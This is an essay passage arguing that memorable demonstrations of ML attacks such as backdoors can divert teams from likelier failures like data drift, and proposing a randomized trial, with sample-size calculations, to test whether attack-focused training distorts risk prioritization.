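People tend to consider an event more likely if they can easily think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A model that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a sticker is easy to remember, but few people remember a model that slowly became less accurate as shopping habits changed. A team that has just seen an impressive attack may therefore neglect a failure that is more likely and does more damage.

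Suppose the payment company sees an accurate demonstration of a backdoor and responds by spending its 50,000 euros on checking software libraries. If backdoors have an expected loss of 10,000 euros a year, the checks can save at most that much. Better monitoring for the same price might have cut the expected loss from drift from 80,000 euros a year to 40,000. The company would then be at least 30,000 euros a year worse off because of the demonstration.

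Incident databases can distort priorities in the same way. RiskRAG prioritizes risks that have caused recorded harm. Rao and colleagues warn that this could draw too much attention to some risks and too little to others if the database is biased.

There is little direct evidence of such harm. The survey by Grosse and colleagues, for example, didn't ask people who had taken a course to compare attacks with drift. Participants in the RiskLens study agreed more strongly that they now considered a broader range of risks (mean 4.24, apparently out of 5) than that their way of setting priorities had improved (3.52). A tool that adds risks to a list without helping people rank them could well make crowding out more likely.

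Awareness of attacks might also help a team find accidental failures. An engineer who asks who can change the fraud labels will learn about deliberately false disputes, and probably also about mistaken ones from honest customers. Trainers could encourage this by pairing every attack with an accident that has the same effect and asking how likely each is.

### A trial that would settle more

A better study would measure both kinds of risk and compare teams that differ only in their training. Researchers could recruit development teams from many companies and randomly choose which ones receive a day of training on attacks. The others would spend the day on a neutral subject, such as writing clear design documents. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals makes sense because colleagues would talk to each other about the training.

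A month later, every team would examine the same new design, for example a model that selects insurance claims for investigation and retrains on the investigators' findings. The teams would list the risks they see, rank the five most important, and change the design within a fixed budget. Beforehand, independent experts would agree on 20 security risks and 20 failure risks in the design and estimate how serious each is. They would also accept valid risks that they had missed.

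The people who score the lists must not know which teams had the training. Words such as "backdoor" could reveal a team's training, so an assistant would first replace technical terms with plain descriptions. Two scorers would then independently record the security risks, the failure risks and the entries that make no sense for this design. They would also check whether a team's top five include the risks the experts consider most serious, since a team could find many trivial attacks and still miss a serious risk such as drift.

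The number of teams depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common approximation is

teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Suppose the number of security risks that teams find has a standard deviation of 3, and the training is expected to add two. The trial then needs 16 × (3/2)² = 36 teams per group. If the training also causes teams to overlook one failure risk, and the standard deviation is the same, detecting this takes 16 × (3/1)² = 144 teams per group. A trial with 36 teams per group would miss this effect about 70% of the time. It could show that the training helps teams find security risks without showing whether it also makes them overlook failure risks.

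A baseline test would reduce the number of teams needed. If all teams examine another design before the training, and their scores on the two designs correlate at 0.7, the researchers need only about half as many teams. They could repeat the exercise with a third design after six months to see whether the effect lasts.

The lists would still not show whether the changed designs are safer. To find out, the researchers could build and attack the designs from a smaller number of teams, as Appel suggests for documentation. They should also run the same systems on data that have drifted, because a defence that stops attacks may slow the model's adaptation to real changes.

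A single company is unlikely to have 72 development teams available. But a company that plans to train all its teams anyway can train them in random order and test them all on the same design once half have been trained. With 12 teams, the payment company would reliably detect only a difference of about five risks or more. Several companies could combine their results if they used the same design and scoring rules.
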